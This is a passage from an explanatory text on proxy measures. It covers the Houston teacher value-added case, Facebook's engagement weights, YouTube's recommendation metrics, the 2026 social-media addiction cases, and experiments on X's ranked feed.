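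He dismissed the other claims, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. He wrote that the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and that the teachers' own expert had agreed that EVAAS scores were correlated with teachers' effects on test results. The ruling is about whether a teacher can find an error, and doesn't establish how many errors there were or whether teaching in Houston got better or worse. Education Week (2017) reports that the teachers also claimed the system put teachers of high-achieving pupils at risk of lower scores. This could happen if those pupils already scored near the top of the test and had little room to improve.

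The district stopped using EVAAS in 2016 and settled the case before trial in October 2017. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge, according to a union press release reposted by Ravitch (2017). It also paid $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said the agreement would end such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's requirements.

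### Where the better results came from

The hiring test was harder to game than a teacher's value-added score, because an applicant typically fills in such a questionnaire once, without knowing which answers count. A teacher has all year to prepare pupils for a test whose general form is known, and the Texarkana contractors even taught the answers. If many employers used the same questionnaire, applicants would probably start to share the best answers, and its makers would have to check whether it still predicted anything.

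The employers could also compare the test with an outcome they cared about, which was how many days people stayed in the job. A school that wants its pupils to become capable adults has to wait years to find out whether they do, and until then it may only be able to compare its test results with other test results.

The gains in Washington may have come from the way the system used human judgement. Low stakes can't explain them, because a teacher's job could depend on a few points. Observers rated the lessons, and a fixed rule then combined their ratings with the other measures. The managers at the 15 service firms instead received a score and decided for themselves how much to believe it. Kuncel and colleagues found that experts lose accuracy when they combine information themselves, which suggests that people's observations can be useful even when their overall verdicts are unreliable.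 The recruiters in the Philippines made the final decision and still got good results, but they had more complete interviews and gave more weight to a test.

Classroom observations add information to an evaluation only if the observers are free to disagree with the other measures. The Houston teachers alleged that supervisors had to make their classroom ratings match the EVAAS scores. The district denied this, and the court found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question open. If the teachers were right, a principal who had watched an excellent lesson would have had to mark it down to match a low EVAAS score, and test results would have counted for much more than their official half of the evaluation.

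## Facebook and YouTube: replacing one engagement target with another

Nobody at Facebook or YouTube could look at more than a tiny fraction of the posts and videos that could appear on each user's screen, so software ranks them by predicting how people will respond. Both companies have at some point decided that they were optimizing for the wrong response and picked another.

### How weights order a feed

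When someone opens a feed, the software gathers the posts that person could see, such as those from friends, groups and pages they follow. Models trained on past behaviour estimate the chance that the person will like each post, comment on it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here p₁ is the chance of the first action and w₁ is its weight. The post with the highest score goes to the top. The models can learn the chances from data, but somebody at the company has to set the weights, such as how many likes a comment is worth.

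Suppose a user might see either a friend's wedding photo or an attack on a politician, and the models make these predictions:

| Action | Chance for the photo | Chance for the attack | Old weight | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 30% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji reaction | 5% | 6% | 1 | 5 |
| Long comment | 1% | 4% | 1 | 30 |

With the old weights, the photo scores 0.36 and the attack 0.20, so the photo ranks first. With the new weights, the photo scores 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.85 and the attack scores 0.10 + 0.30 + 1.20 = 1.60. The order reverses even though the predictions are the same. If likes and reactions keep their new weights, the attack ranks first when a comment is worth more than five likes.

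The predictions in this example are invented, and real feeds use many more, but the new weights are close to ones Facebook used.

### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new goal for the News Feed, the scroll of posts where users spent most of their time. Product managers would shift from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. Zuckerberg said research showed that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but thought that time would be more valuable.

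Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe a second motive in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, using internal documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. The company feared that users might eventually leave. According to Metz, who saw other internal documents for CNN, Facebook settled on its plan in December 2017 and launched it early in 2018.

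The two motives are compatible. In a training video, an employee said that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. But the motives need different evidence of success. A rise in comments would show that people were interacting more, which was the commercial aim, without showing that anyone felt better.

The new metric was called *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz report the points that Facebook gave each action when it measured the results:

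| Action | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The extra weight for emoji was slightly older, and *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces it to 2017. Every value in the table is positive, so an angry argument under a post could earn as many points as a long exchange of congratulations.

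In some respects the change worked. Time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Tests in August 2018 showed that the decline in comments had slowed and that the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down, which MSI did not measure.

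### Outrage and the political parties

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all 16,000 comments had counted as significant, they would have earned 480,000 points before any multiplier, the same as 480,000 likes. Peretti wrote that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform", while self-care articles and animal stories had trouble reaching readers.

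Peretti had a reason to attack the change, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, but Facebook's own data scientists took his complaint seriously. They described "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news in a memo, and found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. In April 2019, the researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, which the team attributed to the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to use them, "but ultimately 'you use what works'". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had even shifted their policy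 positions.

These are the parties' own estimates, and a party that has become nastier may want to blame Facebook. But the admissions make the parties look bad, and they made them privately to the company that controlled the feed. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, measured what people wrote and found 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages over the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. This figure is harder to interpret than the parties' estimates because the period began before Facebook changed the feed, and the clashes alone would have made many people angrier.

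There is therefore fairly good evidence that the weights influenced what publishers and parties posted, but weaker evidence that readers became more hostile. Controlled experiments that show different feeds to similar users are a better way to study readers. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions" and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. This is true, but the company's researchers had made the narrower claim that the new weights rewarded division.

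### The fixes Facebook adopted

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of *deep reshares*, posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Facebook's staff later focused on *downstream MSI*, a part of the formula that raised a post's score if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again.

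Suppose, as a simplified example, that a user has a 5% chance of resharing a post and that each reshare leads on average to 20 points of activity among other people. The downstream term then adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 point to the post's score, more than the wedding photo's whole score of 0.85.

In early tests, false content spread less when Facebook reduced downstream MSI for civic and health posts. Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020 and was making similar changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change. According to the memo she wrote after briefing Zuckerberg, he was open to a test but did not think Facebook could "go broad", and the company would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

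This resembles the problem that Amazon gave the Soteria team, with the roles exchanged. Amazon's analysts looked for the highest productivity that would keep injuries below a threshold. Facebook's staff could reduce false and divisive content only as far as engagement allowed:

minimise H(p), subject to M(p) ≥ M₀

H(p) is the amount of harmful content under a ranking policy *p*, M(p) is the MSI that policy produces, and M₀ is roughly the current MSI level. If a kind of false post attracts many comments, removing its ranking advantage will lower M(p), so the rule tends to block the fixes that would have the most effect.

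In August 2021, more than a year after Stepanov's briefing, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said the company had concluded that, for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits. He also said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company employed a team to find and reduce the resulting problems.

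A Facebook employee warned that giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a like could fill feeds with more controversial than agreeable content, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. The company's data scientists later confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and toxicity, as the Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions* recounts. Facebook lowered the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were just as active as before.

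The phrase "five points for anger" can exaggerate the importance of this one emoji. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on the feed as a whole. That average is a poor guide to political posts, where angry reactions are presumably more common. Even on those posts, comments may have mattered more than angry reactions. If four-fifths of the predicted reactions to the political attack in the earlier example are angry, setting their weight to zero lowers its score from 1.60 to 1.36. It still scores well above the wedding photo, because 1.20 of those points come from comments.

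### YouTube's views, watch time and surveys

YouTube's early recommendations relied on clicks, and the company measured success by the number of views. A misleading title and a well-chosen still image could earn a view even if the video was bad. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, described the problem in a 2021 company blog post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on what appears to be match footage and find somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. The fan then tries another video, which is no better, and each failed attempt counts as a view.

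In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its recommendations and made it the main measure of success. Suppose 100 people see a misleading video in their recommendations, and 10 click but leave after 30 seconds. Another 100 see an honest video, and four click and watch for 10 minutes each. The misleading video gets more views, 10 to four, but the honest one gets more watch time, 40 minutes to five. According to Goodrow, views fell by 20% immediately. YouTube kept the change anyway because it believed viewers were getting more value.

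The company then set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, roughly ten times the level when it set the goal. It reached that total in October. Targeting watch time had dealt with misleading thumbnails, but it gave creators a reason to stretch a five-minute explanation to fifteen. An hour of viewing also counted the same whether someone was enjoying a lecture or was too tired to turn off the screen. Goodrow admitted staying up late watching random videos and wrote that YouTube did not want people to regret the time they spent watching.

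YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Time spent on a video counts as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five stars. Most people never answer a survey, so a model trained on the answers predicts how everyone else would have rated the video. YouTube holds back some answers from training to check the predictions.

The survey adds a *stated preference*, what people say they want when asked. This is a better guide to regret than watch time, but for most videos nobody answers the survey, so the software has to predict the answer. If people who fill in surveys have different tastes from those who ignore them, the model will learn the wrong tastes, and checking it against more survey answers will not reveal the error.

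Viewers can also be satisfied with videos that misinform them. Someone who believes that the Earth is flat may give five stars to a video supporting that belief. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules or misinform people in harmful ways, such as by promoting a fake cure for a serious illness. It employed people to assess videos and trained its software on their assessments. By the end of the year, YouTube said, Americans were spending 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. YouTube both defined "borderline" and measured the viewing time, so outsiders cannot easily check the figure.

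None of these measures fully replaced the ones before it. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), by Zhao, Hong and colleagues at Google, describes a YouTube ranking system that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and time watched, and satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals, then combines the predictions using weights that engineers tune by hand. YouTube's changes thus added information and human assessments to the ranking, whereas Facebook's 2018 change mostly moved weight from one kind of recorded action to another.

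### Time-spent goals in court

Time spent became a legal issue in early 2026, in a Los Angeles trial over the design of Instagram and YouTube. Meta, formerly Facebook, Inc., owns both Facebook and Instagram. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, or KGM, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

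Section 230, an American law, shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on features such as *infinite scroll*, which keeps adding posts as the user moves down the page, and *autoplay*, which starts the next video without a click. They argued that the companies had built these features to keep young people on the apps, and they needed evidence of the companies' aims to support that argument.

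Zuckerberg testified on 18 February. He had previously told Congress that he did not give the Instagram team goals for increasing the time people spend. Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury several documents that seemed to contradict this:

- In emails from 2015, Zuckerberg pressed for a 12% increase in the time users spent in the app, according to *Zuckerberg grilled in court over social media harms on teens*.
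- A 2022 document listed "milestones" in which average daily use of Instagram would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026, an increase of 15%.
- Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, credited short videos with raising time spent to record levels, and described being on course to overtake TikTok by that measure as a personal "stretch goal".

Zuckerberg said Instagram used to have goals for time spent but now focused on "utility and value", according to KQ2. The Daily Journal reports that he described time spent as a "proxy" for whether people found the platform valuable and as a way to compare Instagram with its competitors. He also denied trying to maximise time spent in any given month, according to Quartz.

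A forecast of 46 minutes is a target only if teams design features to reach it, or if a shortfall affects somebody's budget or bonus. The milestones alone do not show that this happened. The 2015 emails and Mosseri's stretch goal are clearer evidence that executives wanted the number to rise. The milestones were also averages across Instagram, so they do not show how much more time Meta wanted from teenagers. Other documents did discuss young users, and one said that to "win big with teens", the company had to "bring them in as tweens".

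### Verdicts, settlement and appeals

Three American cases reached a result between March and August 2026:

| Case | Result | Money | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaley v. Meta and Google, Los Angeles | Jury found both companies negligent | $6 million | Both companies appealed in July |
| New Mexico v. Meta | Jury found violations of state law | $375 million in penalties, then $567 million to address harms | Meta disagrees and said in July that it would appeal the jury's verdict |
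| States v. Meta, Oakland | Settlement during the trial | Up to about $17.2 billion over ten years | Judge entered it on 26 August |

The Los Angeles jury reached its verdict on 25 March after about 40 hours of deliberation. A majority agreed that the companies' negligence had been a substantial factor in harming Kaley. WCCB Charlotte's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* reports that jurors also found the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which allowed punitive damages. Under the split in AllSides' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026), Meta's share of the damages comes to $4.2 million and that of Google, which owns YouTube, to $1.8 million.

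The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused both companies a new trial in June. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube did so six days later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The companies were to submit their arguments later. At trial, YouTube had argued that it is a video platform, not social media. Both companies had also objected that the evidence strayed into users' content, which Section 230 protects.

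California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states to try their claims that Meta had violated consumer protection laws. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) explains that the jury was only advisory and the judge would have made the final ruling. The trial began in Oakland on 18 August and ended eight days later with a settlement covering most of the country. Meta denies the allegations, and the settlement contains no admission of liability, so the case produced no finding about Instagram's design.

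The settlement will change the apps, however. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and hidden like counts. Teenagers will also be able to choose a non-personalised feed. According to PPC Land (2026), this feed will show posts from friends and followed accounts in chronological order, and Meta has until late December 2026 to offer it. Meta has until late February 2027 to introduce some of the other changes, so it is too early to know their effects.

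The daily limit is itself a proxy for harmful use. A teenager can watch distressing videos for 90 minutes without reaching the two-hour limit, or reach it by watching harmless ones. Videos of 22 minutes or more do not count towards the limit, and PPC Land regards this exemption as an incentive to steer teenagers towards longer videos. The exemption does not cover videos made by joining short clips together or padded with silence or a still image, evidently to prevent gaming.

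Meta (2026) argues that restrictions on one app will send teenagers to another and has called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules. If the main competitors accept comparable terms, Meta's limit will drop to one hour per app.

### What the verdicts leave unsettled about harm

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person. In an American civil case, the plaintiff needs to show only that this is more likely than not. A verdict for her does not establish how many other teenagers the same features have harmed, or how badly. The New Mexico penalty does not establish this either, because it was based on a count of violations of state law rather than of injured children. PPC Land reports that the jury found 75,000 violations, which makes the penalty $5,000 for each.

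The evidence is mixed. Scientific American (2026) reports that some research has found social media to have an addictive effect roughly like that of gambling, with young people especially vulnerable. Other studies have found that young people who use social media in moderation score higher on well-being than those who don't use it. Neither pattern shows a cause by itself. Teenagers with many friends may be happier and also have more reason to use Instagram a little, while unhappy teenagers may use it for hours because they are unhappy.

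Some of Meta's own research, which came out during the Los Angeles trial, indicated that teenagers who had been through trauma were more likely to overuse social media, and that parental supervision could not prevent compulsive use. These findings are a reason to take particular care with vulnerable users, and they undermine the idea that parents can easily solve the problem. But they also mean that some heavy users were already in distress, so a simple comparison of heavy and light users would exaggerate the app's effect. Meta says publicly that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can trace it to one app, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports.

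The documents about time spent do not resolve this, because they concern what executives wanted, not what happened to users. Changing one feature for some teenagers but not for similar ones would give better evidence. The settlement may help a little, because Meta must give an independent auditor data on how well the new break reminders work, and the auditor must publish a summary of each report. Meta also says the agreement will establish an independent research foundation with access to data from consenting users, but PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the settlement documents.

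### Editors, product staff and users

A newspaper editor can put a dull but important story about the water supply on the front page, but the same story will reach few people on Facebook if the software predicts few comments. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, ABC News's by 12% and that of Breitbart, a right-wing news site, by 46%. Facebook had said that it wanted people to see less from publishers, so the fall in traffic isn't evidence that the change went wrong. Peretti complained that editors were losing control over what they published as well as how many people saw it.

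Leaving more to human judgement would have had its own problems. Republican leaders complained to Facebook in June 2018 that political videos were doing worse. Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign, called "healthy" a "cover word" for reducing the spread of conservative content. A company with billions of users would face such accusations constantly if its staff decided how widely to show each political post, whereas a formula at least applies the same points to every party.

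Facebook's data scientists could see that reshares were spreading falsehoods and could propose a remedy, but they also had to show that it would not lower MSI by much. Ending the extra weight for angry reactions turned out not to reduce activity, which made the change easy to keep, but Stepanov's proposal might have reduced it. Zuckerberg could still accept such a loss, as he had accepted a fall in time spent in 2018, so the metric restricted the staff far more than him.

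Users had the least say over the weights. They could hide a post or unfollow its author, but a long comment objecting to a lie could push the lie higher in other people's feeds. Few would have known that their comment might count as much as 30 likes. On the chronological feed that Meta has agreed to offer teenagers, such a comment will not affect the post's position.

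## X: engagement ranking compared with what users say they want

In 2023, X (Twitter until July of that year) offered both a ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers could compare them without the company's help. The ranked feed, much like Facebook's, combined predictions of what each user would do. In April 2023 it used ten predictions, including the chance that someone would reply, repost or linger on a post for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether this system chose posts that people said they wanted.

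### The ten top-ranked posts and the ten newest

The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 through a website that pays people to take part in studies. All said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that covered the screen while it collected the first ten posts in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from the accounts each participant followed, mixed the two sets in random order, and asked the participant the same questions about every post.

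People could take part once in each of four rounds, so the 806 participants gave 1,730 sets of answers. The two sets of ten posts had an average of 2.35 posts in common, according to a supplement to the 2023 preprint by Milli, Carroll and colleagues.

The comparison separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom people follow. Someone who follows furious commentators will see furious posts in any order, but the ranking can still make the feed angrier than those accounts would make it. An earlier version of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* gives the shares for political posts, as judged by the participants themselves:

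| Political posts that | Ranked feed | Newest posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| expressed hostility to the opposing side | 46% | 38% |
| came from the reader's own side | 50% | 48% |
| came from the other side | 16% | 11% |

The last two rows do not fit the common idea that ranking hides opposing views, since the ranked feed contained more posts from the other side. But participants felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked posts than after reading the newest ones, and slightly better about their own side.

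The ranked posts also made people angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and a little sadder, happier and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings and keep the versions that bring users back.

Participants in the audit said, for each post, whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it. Across all topics, they wanted the ranked posts slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. The ranking did worst on politics, where they wanted the ranked posts less than the newest ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the platform.

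The participants were younger than the Twitter users in a 2020 national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% compared with 43%). They also judged posts one at a time, whereas people normally scroll through a feed. The audit may understate the effect of ranking because it covers a single moment. If people have learned to write angry posts because the ranking promotes them, those posts will appear in the chronological feed too.

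### Re-ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed for each person. They scored each post 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if not. They kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty posts, breaking ties at random. For example, someone who wanted seven posts, was indifferent to six and rejected seven would get all seven wanted posts and three of the six indifferent ones.

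Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. Its posts were less partisan and less hostile. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents, along with hostility aimed at the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level. For example, a Democrat would see fewer Republicans insulting Democrats, but about as many Democrats insulting Republicans. Readers felt no better about either side after seeing this feed than after seeing Twitter's.

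The researchers tried a variant that broke ties in favour of posts without hostility. In the example, this affects only which three of the six indifferent posts the person sees, so it satisfies stated preferences equally well. The variant greatly reduced hostile content and did not increase the share of posts from the reader's own side. However, it no longer relies only on what users want, because somebody has decided that hostility is bad and has to define it.

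This was a simulation with about twenty posts per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Polite posts from the other side may have been scarce in such a small pool, and a platform with millions of posts might find some that people welcome. Nobody used the re-ranked feeds, so the simulation can't show whether people would have come back to them.

### Why people engage with posts they don't want

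*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of how online feeds can mistake what users do for what they want. A party host makes the same mistake by refilling a bowl of crisps that a guest emptied without wanting to. In the model, the platform aims only to benefit its users, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour, not from pursuing advertising money.

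Each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. The considered self decides whether to open the app and when it has had enough. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if an item hooks it, the user goes on to the next item regardless of what the considered self wants. Four numbers determine the outcome:

- *v* is the average value of an item while the considered self is still interested;
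- *W* is the value of what the user could have done with the same time;
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered self wants another;
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self.

The averages for one visit are then:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted. The second covers the items the user watched after having had enough, each of which wastes time worth W.

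Suppose that a wanted video is worth 1.5, the time it takes is worth 1, and q is 0.9. The considered self then wants ten videos on average and gains 0.5 from each. The platform starts to pick videos that are more tempting but no better:

| Chance that a video hooks the impulsive self | Videos viewed per visit | Unwanted videos | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 1 | 4 |
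| 75% | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| 80% | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would average 19 videos and leave the user worse off by 4, so the considered self stops opening the app. The platform would see viewing climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and note that people who publicly delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

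A platform can't tell from viewing alone whether a change helped. If it had instead found videos that held the considered self's interest for an average of 13 videos, with none that kept the impulsive self watching, people would have watched the same number, but the benefit would have been 6.5, more than three times as much.

Tempting content is not always bad. Suppose more tempting videos are also more enjoyable, so that wanted videos are worth 1.7 each when half of them hook the impulsive self and 1.8 when three-quarters do. Viewing then rises from 10 to 11 to 13, while the net benefit rises from 5 to 6 and falls back to 5. More viewing indicates a greater benefit only up to a point, much like the extremal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

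The model is theoretical, and it defines a user's welfare as the considered self's benefit alone. Someone who enjoyed videos they never planned to watch might object to that choice. Still, the model explains how the ranked feed could take up more of people's time while showing them political posts they wanted less.

People may also engage deliberately, rather than on impulse, with posts they don't want more of, for example by replying to a false claim after careful thought. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American X users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. Users' values tended to match those in posts from accounts they followed, with an average correlation of 0.30, but to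 conflict with those the ranking favoured, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values. Replies fitted less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values on average. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that arguing with a post can therefore bring a user more posts like it, and they call for an experiment to test this. The idea is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, or about 65 replies if that share applies to the 961 actions the researchers could match with values.

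### Experiments on political attitudes

The audit recorded how people felt just after reading a post, and those feelings may fade within hours. Researchers have tested whether feeds change what people think by altering the feeds of randomly chosen users for days or months and surveying them afterwards.

In cooperation with Meta, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for up to three months during the 2020 US election. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the change substantially altered the political content of the feeds and reduced people's use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

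Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's involvement. They paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, which was randomly assigned. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed, which is the default, and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off.

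Switching users from X's chronological feed to its ranked feed moved their views about policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index. Among those who switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 40.9% among those who switched and 33.4% among those who stayed. Switching users from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed none of the political attitudes measured. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

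*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment that left X's ranking in place and moved only certain political posts. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

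The 1,256 participants used X for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the changes applied for the last seven. In one experiment, a browser extension pushed flagged posts so far down that participants saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. In another, it added flagged posts and participants saw 23% more. Participants then rated how warmly they felt about the opposing party, from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees cooler. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that Americans' feelings about the opposing party normally take about three years to cool by that much. The estimates are imprecise, and the true warming could be from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

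| Experiment | Change to the feed | Duration | Political attitudes | Use of the platform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked to chronological | Up to 3 months | No detectable change | Fell |
| X, 2023 | Ranked to chronological | 7 weeks | No detectable change | Small fall, possibly due to chance |
| X, 2023 | Chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | More conservative on policy and news | Rose |
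| X, 2024 | Fewer hostile political posts | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | No clear change |
| X, 2024 | More hostile political posts | 7 days | 2.5 degrees cooler to the other party | No clear change |

These results conflict less than they appear to. The two experiments that switched a ranking off agree with each other, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest why switching it on has a different effect. People who moved to X's ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so those activists' posts would still appear after someone switched the ranking off. A user who has had the ranked feed for years may already have followed accounts this way, and seven weeks without the ranking doesn't undo those follows.

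The explanation is uncertain because users on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may differ from others in ways that also affect how they react, such as wanting more control. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but couldn't adjust for personality.

Switching to a chronological feed is also a weak test of whether hostile posts do harm, because the Twitter audit found plenty of them among the newest posts too. The switch changes many other things at once. On X, it more than doubles the share of posts from news organisations and reduces the share from entertainment accounts. Piccardi and colleagues tested hostile content much more directly by removing nearly all such posts from view.

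The outcomes differ too. An opinion about a current investigation is probably easier to shift than loyalty to a party, which may be why Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on the opinion but not on party loyalty. The platforms also had different owners and were studied at different times, and X's ranking favoured conservative posts in 2023. An algorithm that favoured both sides equally might not move average opinion.

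These experiments couldn't measure what happens when a ranking changes for everyone. If only a few thousand people see fewer attacks on politicians, the political staff who write them won't notice and will keep writing them. The Polish party that told Facebook it had turned to negative posts was responding to a change for all users. An experiment on individuals misses that response, so a finding of no effect doesn't show that the ranking is harmless when it applies to everyone.

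### What surveys and chronological feeds get wrong

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, because survey answers may not predict behaviour and may reflect what people think the researcher wants to hear. Someone who asks for more foreign news may skip every foreign story. A stated preference is therefore a proxy too, for what the person would choose after careful thought.

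Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. To reduce the temptation to give respectable answers, the researchers asked them to design a feed for an invented person rather than for themselves. The participants chose more reliable sources than an engagement-based feed offered and judged the result more satisfying. They also kept some entertaining posts and took the invented person's social relationships into account.

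Designing for somebody else may reduce one bias and add another, since it is easy to prescribe serious news for a stranger. Kim and colleagues also wanted to study how people explain the gap between their stated and actual preferences, so they left out four people whose preferences matched. Their study is useful for that purpose but can't show how common the gap is.

A platform that uses surveys also has to predict most of the answers, as YouTube does, whereas it has click data for everything. Milli and colleagues recommend giving surveys more weight and keeping engagement as a second source of information.

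Chronological order avoids these predictions but has other drawbacks for users. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that platforms like Twitter receive about 400 million new posts a day, of which a user reads a few hundred. Even someone who follows only a few hundred accounts may miss most of what they post. Chronological order also favours whoever posts most often. An account with 50 posts a day takes up 50 places, while a friend who announces a new baby takes up one, which may be far down the feed by the evening. Participants in the Twitter audit wanted the ranked posts slightly more than the chronological ones overall.

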